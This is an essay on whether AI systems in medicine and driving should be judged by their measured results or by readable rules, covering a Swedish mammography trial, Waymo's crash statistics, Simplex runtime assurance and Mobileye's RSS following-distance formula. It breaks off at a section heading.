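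In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging medical decision models by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks doctors should likewise be free to use a decision model for a particular task if rigorous tests show that it beats the alternatives at that task.

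Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London doesn't extend this scepticism to every field. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to justify a design from principles, but doctors know much less about the causes they deal with, so test results in medicine are often more trustworthy than theories. Driving seems to fall in between. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance from physics, but nobody has a good theory for predicting what someone on a scooter will do.

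Human decisions are also hard to inspect. A doctor who weighs a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations that nobody else can examine, and the reasons the doctor gives afterwards may be rationalisations. A driving examiner judges learners by how they drive and doesn't need to know how their brains work. But the comparison with people is limited, because examiners know roughly how people who pass the test go on to drive, whereas a new kind of network might fail in ways no human would. Different drivers also make mistakes largely independently, while thousands of cars in a fleet can share the same fault.

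The argument has moral force because refusing a better system can harm people. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnosis means more missed disease. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing autonomous vehicles sooner, so that they improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

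Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend the preference for readable models against the charge that it is a lethal prejudice. One difficulty with the charge is that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor understands it and acts on it sensibly. London's standard partly answers this objection, because it requires trials that measure patient outcomes, which depend on the doctors as well as the model. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against black boxes unconvincing for medical AI in general, but compelling for systems that act autonomously, which include robotaxis.

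London also responds to the case of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. London argues that the prediction was correct, given the care that hospitals normally provided, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home without testing it for that purpose. This seems right, but it makes testing harder. Checking the model against more hospital records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial that sent some asthma patients home would have exposed it but endangered them, whereas Caruana and colleagues saw it on a graph.

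### A randomised trial of AI-supported mammography

The kind of evidence London wants now exists for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system also highlighted suspicious areas. Because the women were assigned at random, differences in their underlying health are unlikely to explain a large difference in results.

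The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. In this non-inferiority trial, the researchers decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above the standard one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, the procedure narrowly passed. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

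The trial gives fairly good evidence that radiologists with AI find more cancers at screening. They detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI procedure also took less of the radiologists' time. Getting these results did not require knowing how the network worked. However, the trial tested a procedure in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

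### Waymo's record

The best evidence about driverless cars compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, since nobody has randomly assigned people to streets with and without robotaxis. Waymo publishes the largest such comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

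These two figures give the counts. If 55 is about 94.8% of the expected number, the expected number is 55 / 0.948, or about 58, so Waymo must have had about three crashes. The results by city match this, with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The same calculation gives the first three rows of the table. The last four rows break down the injury crashes by type.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected at human rates | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
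|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

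A rate estimated from only three serious crashes is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for the true average over this distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. A fleet averaging 8.8 would have a 2.5% chance of recording three or fewer, and a fleet averaging 0.6 would have a 2.5% chance of recording three or more. Dividing these limits by the human figure of 58 puts Waymo's rate between about 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because this calculation treats the human rate as exactly known.

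A single case can therefore change the headline figure. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, but it counts one as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" until the report arrives. Its published figures imply about three serious crashes both through March and through June, so the Scottsdale crash apparently isn't among them. Adding it would lower the headline figure from 95% to 93%. But the difference from human drivers would disappear only if Waymo had left out about 55 serious crashes.

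### How fair is the comparison?

The human benchmark starts with state records of crashes reported to police and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers restrict both to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads of the kinds Waymo uses, in the counties where it operates. They then reweight the result by location, so if Waymo drives 30% of its miles in a dense district, that district gets 30% of the weight in the benchmark.

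Researchers also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done as badly as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

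The hardest problem is that people don't report every crash. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If I leave out this correction, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes where airbags deploy, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is.

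Critics also object to using average human drivers as the standard, because they include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported favourable results for Waymo under a headline calling the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. As a rough check, if careful drivers would have had only half of the 58 expected crashes, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. Newer cars don't explain much of the gap either. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

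Independent researchers broadly support Waymo's conclusion, though they found a smaller effect using a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

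The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they included only 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed from all companies. If they had included twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been about 37%. Their results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. This is plausible, since Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there, but the two studies also cover different years.

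Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, says that the consistency across cities strengthens the findings and that Waymo takes the problems of comparison seriously in its methods. Her comment is weaker evidence of independent approval than the IIHS study because Waymo (2026) published it in its own announcement. The evidence as a whole strongly suggests that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets, though the exact size of the reduction is much less certain.

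### How much a clean record proves

For deaths, even 271 million miles is not very far. A simple rule shows why. Suppose an event has probability p on each trial, and trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

If a system has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%.

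A record with no crashes therefore shows little unless the benchmark predicts at least three. Waymo's figures for Atlanta, for example, show no serious-injury crashes in more than 5.4 million miles through March 2026. Typical human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would still have a 30% chance of having none (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30).

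Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths in 2016. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and

n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of it at the end of June 2026 and drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed the mark in early July.

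However, the calculation holds only if there have been no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but doesn't report them separately, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. If there has been one death, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed increases to about 435 million miles. It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count that ignores fault might include his death even though it reveals little about how the Waymo drove.

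Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% lower than the human one. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. The human rate would also change in that time; it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

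Waymo can already show a reduction in serious injuries because its benchmark rate for serious crashes is roughly 20 times the national death rate, and because the difference it has to detect is far larger than 20%. Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not settle the question of deaths before release, but they assumed a modest improvement when calculating their larger figures.

### When the software or the roads change

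Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that inferences of this kind assume neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Neither assumption holds for Waymo, which keeps updating its software and expanding to new places. Its published figures combine all software releases. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

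The latest quarter shows roughly how much evidence one software version could accumulate. Between the end of March and the end of June, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's mileage rose from about 50 to 58, while Waymo's actual count apparently stayed at three. If the company had introduced entirely new software on April 1, an auditor could use only the eight expected crashes and the zero that occurred. By the 3/n rule, the new version's crash rate would be at most about 3/8 of the human rate, a reduction of at least 62%. That would still be an impressive result, but a version that had been on the road for a week would have almost no record, because human drivers would be expected to have less than one serious crash over that distance.

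Waymo replies that it tests every new release against set criteria before using it. It also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company says its crash statistics are a check on this process and are not meant to establish that the cars are "safe enough". So even the strongest example of judging a system by its results depends partly on arguments about how engineers built and tested it.

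Updates cause the same problem in medicine. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. In the trial, two radiologists read any mammogram that scored 10, so a change in the scores also changes who gets a second reader. Hospitals that use the new version are relying on the trial plus an assumption that the change did no harm.

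Even unchanged software may need adjusting when it moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted so much that they needed to reset the threshold for flagging a possible cancer.

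### What an average can hide

A system can have an excellent average and still handle some situations badly. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Closed ramps make up a tiny fraction of all driving, so a serious weakness there would barely affect the overall crash rate. Waymo's comparison may also have missed some of these incidents, because it excludes freeways and counts only collisions.

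The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each group and situation. In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, rear-end crashes are a relative weak spot, accounting for nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of these. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The counts cannot show whether Waymo's cars sometimes provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly, and an auditor would need the sensor recordings to find out.

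Breaking results down by category has two limits. Someone has to think of the right category and record it, and each category contains fewer events than the whole. Gommers and colleagues could check that the gain in detection held across ages and levels of breast density because their trial was large. A city with 1.2 expected serious crashes has too few for a useful comparison, and construction zones within that city would have even fewer.

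Crash statistics leave out some harms. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. They want companies to consider how the car moves and the safety of both its riders and the people it passes. Their objection is to which results people measure, so those who favor judging systems by their results could accept it and measure more of them.

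### Getting evidence before people are at risk

The most troubling objection is that real results arrive only after people have faced the danger. Medical trials limit this problem by getting participants' consent, which pedestrians around driverless cars in Phoenix have not given, and by letting researchers stop early. London mentions a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that ended early because people at high risk of lung cancer were getting more cancer with the supplements than without them.

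Simulation can provide some evidence in advance. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but software may cause different crashes from the ones humans cause. A simulation also depends on its designers' assumptions about how other people will react.

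Researchers can also run a system silently on live cases. The British mammography researchers did this with 9,266 cases and found the threshold problem without letting the AI affect anyone's care. Silent running works less well for cars, because a car's actions change what happens next on the road.

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. A company might start with a few cars in quiet areas and expand only if the results are good. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule, a million miles without one would be meaningful evidence. But only about 0.2 serious crashes would be expected over the same distance. Early decisions therefore have to rely on minor crashes as a guide to severe ones, even though a system that is good at avoiding minor crashes could be bad at avoiding severe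 ones.

Monitoring after release is the last safeguard, and UN rules on automated driving require it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current US data system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and of the companies in the study, only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. IIHS counted ten reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but without its mileage, IIHS could not tell whether that was a good record or a terrible one.

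## The case for readable limits around a learned core

A crash record takes years to build, and an auditor cannot assume that it still applies after a major software update. Supporters of a third position want some assurance before a system is deployed, without requiring anyone to interpret a neural network. Under their approach, a learned model would analyze the scene and propose an action, and a small set of explicit rules could veto or replace that proposal, so an auditor could concentrate on the rules.

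### A complex controller with a simple backup

Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program proven to sort every list correctly and a fast one too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast program if a small verified program supervises it. The supervisor lets the fast program rearrange items but never add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

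A steering command usually has no single right answer to check it against, so the monitor in the Simplex architecture checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command. The monitor lets the command through if it could and otherwise switches to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and a smaller recovery region inside it, which contains the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves the recovery region.

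Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car braking at a rate b from speed v stops within v²/(2b), so at distance D from the wall it can recover only if

v² ≤ 2·b·D

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor can accept any command from a neural network while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that, provided the monitor starts braking before the gap shrinks to 25 metres. An auditor would need to check the stopping-distance inequality, the brakes and the switch from the network to braking, but not how the network chooses its commands.

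Aviation has used this arrangement for years. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In that case the untrusted controller was a person. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. It normally flies on sophisticated software written for it, but it also carries a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The main software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the second controller can handle.

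According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when that controller changes. This is an advantage over a crash record, because a proof about an unchanged monitor would still hold for a new version of the driving network.

Hobbs and colleagues think that even with such a mechanism, some confidence in the main controller is still necessary. The backup prevents only the harms that its rules describe, and a bad controller could trigger it so often that the car became useless. The guarantee also fails if the monitor or backup malfunctions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

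Even the backup does not have to be readable, so the part an auditor must be able to read can be very small. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks made while the system runs. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

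### Mobileye's rule for following another car

The best-known readable limits for cars come from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it estimates for human drivers. It calculates that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. Instead, it proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. These cover hitting cars from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding crashes that other people start.

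The rule for following assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it accelerates during that time, b_min is the least braking it applies afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before responding. The third is its braking distance, and the fourth is the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

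Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the one in front, which no amount of test driving could establish. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car before it hits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur, and produced code to which the proof still applies.

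But the proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max, and RSS as a whole does not guarantee that there will be no crashes. A car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it, so RSS is designed only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under the model. A fleet could therefore comply perfectly with RSS and still injure people. To find out how many, an auditor would need crash counts that include crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo's do.

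### A correct rule with a wrong input

The formula takes its speeds and distances from perception. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s, but perception reports 20. The monitor still calculates a safe distance of 40.4 metres and lets the car follow at 41. With the true speed, the last term falls from 25 to 6.25 and the safe distance rises to 59.1 metres. The car is 18 metres too close, but its log records compliance because it shows a gap of 41 metres against a required 40.4.

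If the front car then brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car does only the minimum that the rule requires, they collide at about 12 m/s (27 mph). A rear car that kept a steady speed for half a second and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop in time. The cautious assumptions would prevent a collision in some real cases despite this error, though the proof doesn't guarantee it. An auditor who examined the rule, the code and the log would find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the auditor would need separate evidence of the front car's speed, such as raw sensor recordings.

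Missing an object altogether is worse, because the monitor then has no input for the formula. Perception also failed before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a cruise-control system in simulation. The system follows another car and keeps to its lane, using two neural networks to find the lane and the car ahead. Their method assumes a controller that would keep the car safe if perception were perfect. With the networks supplying the controller's inputs, the system was unsafe in 45 scenarios. The tests included rain and fog, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary driving, but it illustrates how bad perception can make a system unsafe even when its controller is sound in theory.

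*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS by arguing that most perception errors don't matter. For example, failing to see an object 50 metres off the road would not change what the car should do. The paper also suggests adding some distance in case the sensors are slightly off. In the example above, an extra 2.4 metres would cover an error of 1 m/s in the front car's speed, but covering an error of 10 m/s would take almost 19 metres, which is a lot to add to every gap.

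Mobileye's own answer is redundancy. Three separately engineered systems, using different technologies, each judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, then the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most

6·c·p²

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than chance would predict. With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c equal to 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is better than one in a billion. Testing one system to that level takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

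The bound depends heavily on c. If the systems failed together 100 times as often as chance predicts, the bound would be 60 times the target. To measure c directly, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are so rare that finding them would take as much driving as the method is supposed to save. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead argue from how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. This is plausible, but it requires the auditor to judge an engineering argument about perception, when the aim was to concentrate on the rules.

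Miao and colleagues try to correct perception while the car is driving. They learn from data the range of true situations that could produce each reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If a reading of 20 m/s could come from a car doing 10, the controller would keep the larger gap. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened trips in the corrected scenarios by only 2.8% on average. The researchers think the other 12 failed because the learned range sometimes left out the true situation. Another neural network produces this range, so part of the safeguard is itself hard to read. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also moves the safeguard to the perception stage, where a learned system and a safety system cooperate.

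### Traffic law that a machine can check

A car can keep its distance perfectly and still drive the wrong way down a street. Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* that learned models should continue to handle perception while a "supervisory reasoning layer" checks the car's actions against traffic law. Engineers could trace each decision to a rule, and a company entering a new country could change the rules without retraining the network. Horrocks has a commercial interest in the argument because he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells a reasoning engine called RDFox. Samsung acquired the firm in 2024 (Tarre, 2026, *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance*).

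In May 2026, the firm announced a project with Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella. In Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Ignite's chief technology officer, Felix Kortmann, said the software translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and produces "deterministic evidence" for European approval. Ignite had already been developing a Traffic Rules Engine with the testing company TÜV Rheinland. According to FORVIA HELLA (2025), the engine assesses planned manoeuvres using sensor data, map data and the relevant country's law. In his November talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance*, Kortmann (2026) described rules that run inside the vehicle and record their conclusions as proof trees.

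A proof tree lists the facts and rules behind a conclusion. For example, a planned path is illegal because the light is red, the light governs this lane, and the path crosses the stop line. An engineer who disagrees can find the faulty step. The tree is better evidence than the reasoning that NVIDIA's Alpamayo model writes out beside its planned path, because the tree's steps produced the verdict. But the tree explains only the verdict, not why the network proposed that path. If the camera system misclassifies a red light as green, the tree will contain a valid argument from a false premise, like the log in the following-distance example.

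The partners' claims go further than this. In a promotional trade article, *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, Larkin (2026) promises evidence of why a vehicle "made every decision". The reports by Computer Weekly and Tarre contain no measurements of how many illegal manoeuvres the software catches or how many legal ones it blocks.

Horrocks's examples suggest such a check would have limits. He mentions self-driving cars in London that entered a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden and repeatedly turned into a no-through road in Shoreditch. A rule against crossing police tape helps only if the car detects the tape. Turning into a no-through road is usually legal, so a check against traffic law might have allowed those turns.

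### Two driving systems in one car

Some manufacturers run a more conventional driving system beside the learned one. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end model, which does most of the driving, with a parallel safety stack that engineers built by classical methods. Waymo's onboard layer for checking proposed paths has a similar purpose. These designs resemble the Boeing 777's two controllers, but a car has to infer its surroundings from images and reflections, while an aircraft's instruments measure its speed and altitude directly.

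An auditor's most important question is whether the two systems share their perception. If both take their list of objects from the same network, neither will react to a cyclist that the network missed. *Synergistic Simplex* warns that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared faults, and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

Another problem with separate perception is that the two systems will sometimes disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports danger, it will brake for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report danger, a miss by either one can cause a crash. The choice between these policies could matter more than anything in the rulebook. Recording the disagreements would give auditors events to study that are far more frequent than crashes, though the record would not include dangers that both systems missed.

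### Conflicting rules, cautious cars and surprises

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose compatible rules for RSS, so it avoids the conflicts between rules that critics object to. On an ordinary road, each nearby car limits how much a car using RSS may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If they had added a rule telling drivers to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, that rule could have conflicted with the need to brake for the car in front.

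Traffic rules can conflict with what a driver needs to do, such as crossing a solid line to get round a crashed lorry. Kortmann says that Ignite's software resolves such conflicts deterministically, so it gives the same answer each time, though that answer could still be wrong. If the priorities are written down, a regulator can read them and object before anyone gets hurt. A network trained on human driving makes similar trade-offs, but they aren't written down anywhere.

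Another objection is that cars with strict limits will drive too timidly. The gap in the worked example depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond, not 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, not 4 | 22.0 m |
| No limit on how hard the front car might brake | 65.4 m |

At 20 m/s, 40.4 metres is a gap of about two seconds and 65.4 metres is more than three. People often follow more closely than the rules allow. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to 14.3 million data points and found that just over half of drivers kept to it strictly. Other drivers may repeatedly cut in front of a car that always complies, and it will have to drop back each time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that the required responses can also be harsh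 enough to make the ride uncomfortable.

Mobileye replies that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. Automated cars can also use less cautious values than people, because they respond faster and brake more effectively. This seems reasonable, but it means that much of the safety judgment is made in choosing a few numbers. In the example, a company could cut the minimum gap by almost half by assuming that its car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and the proof would still hold. An auditor therefore has to test whether the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road with worn tyres.

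The hardest objection concerns situations that nobody foresaw. RSS copes with many of them because its formulas use speeds and distances and don't depend on a list of scenarios. But the formulas can include the assumption that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, the one behind may have no time to stop, and under RSS the resulting crash may be nobody's responsibility. Keeping a safe distance from the next vehicle also doesn't protect a car from a flooded road. Tarre reports that flooded roads led to recalls of self-driving cars in the United States.

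Supporters can reply that the learned core is meant to handle new situations, and that the rules only have to prevent the worst outcomes. They can also add a rule after each incident. When nothing else applies, a car can usually stop, an option a fixed-wing aircraft doesn't have. But stopping is a poor fallback on a level crossing, so the car needs to recognise when it is on one.

Readable limits are harder to write for content moderation than for driving. A platform can write a readable rule that blocks copies of files its moderators have already banned, but there is no formula for how close a new post is to hate speech, as there is for braking distance. The platform can still hold doubtful posts for human review, which does less harm than braking suddenly in traffic, but it usually relies on the learned classifier to identify them.

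## Does seeing the logic show what the system learned?

A platform that wanted to open such a classifier to outsiders could publish the program that trained the classifier, the trained classifier itself, the posts and labels it learned from, or the inputs it received when it scored a particular post. People who call for transparency often don't distinguish between these, although each would let a reader check different things.

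### Four things a company could disclose

The three-rule list for predicting rearrest is a convenient example, because all four parts are simple.

| What the company discloses | In the rearrest example | What a reader can verify from it alone | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The CORELS search program | That the program looks for lists with few errors and few rules | Which rules it found |
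| Fitted rule | The three rules | The prediction for any person | Whether the records were accurate, and whether arrests are a good measure of reoffending |
| Training examples and labels | Florida records, each marked "arrested again" or not | Whom the records cover and what the labels measure | Which of many possible rules came out of the training |
| Live inputs | One defendant's age, sex and prior offences | Whether these facts are right | What the rule does with them |

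Only the fitted rule gives transparency of logic in the strict sense. When that rule is a list, people easily mistake the training code for it, since a programmer can read both, but the same code might produce a quite different list from another state's records. For a neural network, the fitted rule is the set of weights, which an auditor can run on any input but can't read as instructions.

Someone with both the CORELS program and the Florida records could rerun the search and confirm that it gives the published rules, which neither would allow alone. Retraining a large network to check it in the same way would take about as much computation as the original training, and the weights would probably come out slightly different.

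De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, similarly separates collecting data, building a model and using it. De Laat adds that anyone demanding transparency should specify who will receive the information, since a supervisor, an affected person and the general public need different things. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, explain that programmers rarely write discrimination into an algorithm on purpose. It usually comes from how the algorithm and the data interact, so a review of the code alone is very unlikely to find it.

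### Where would the colour of tyres be stored?

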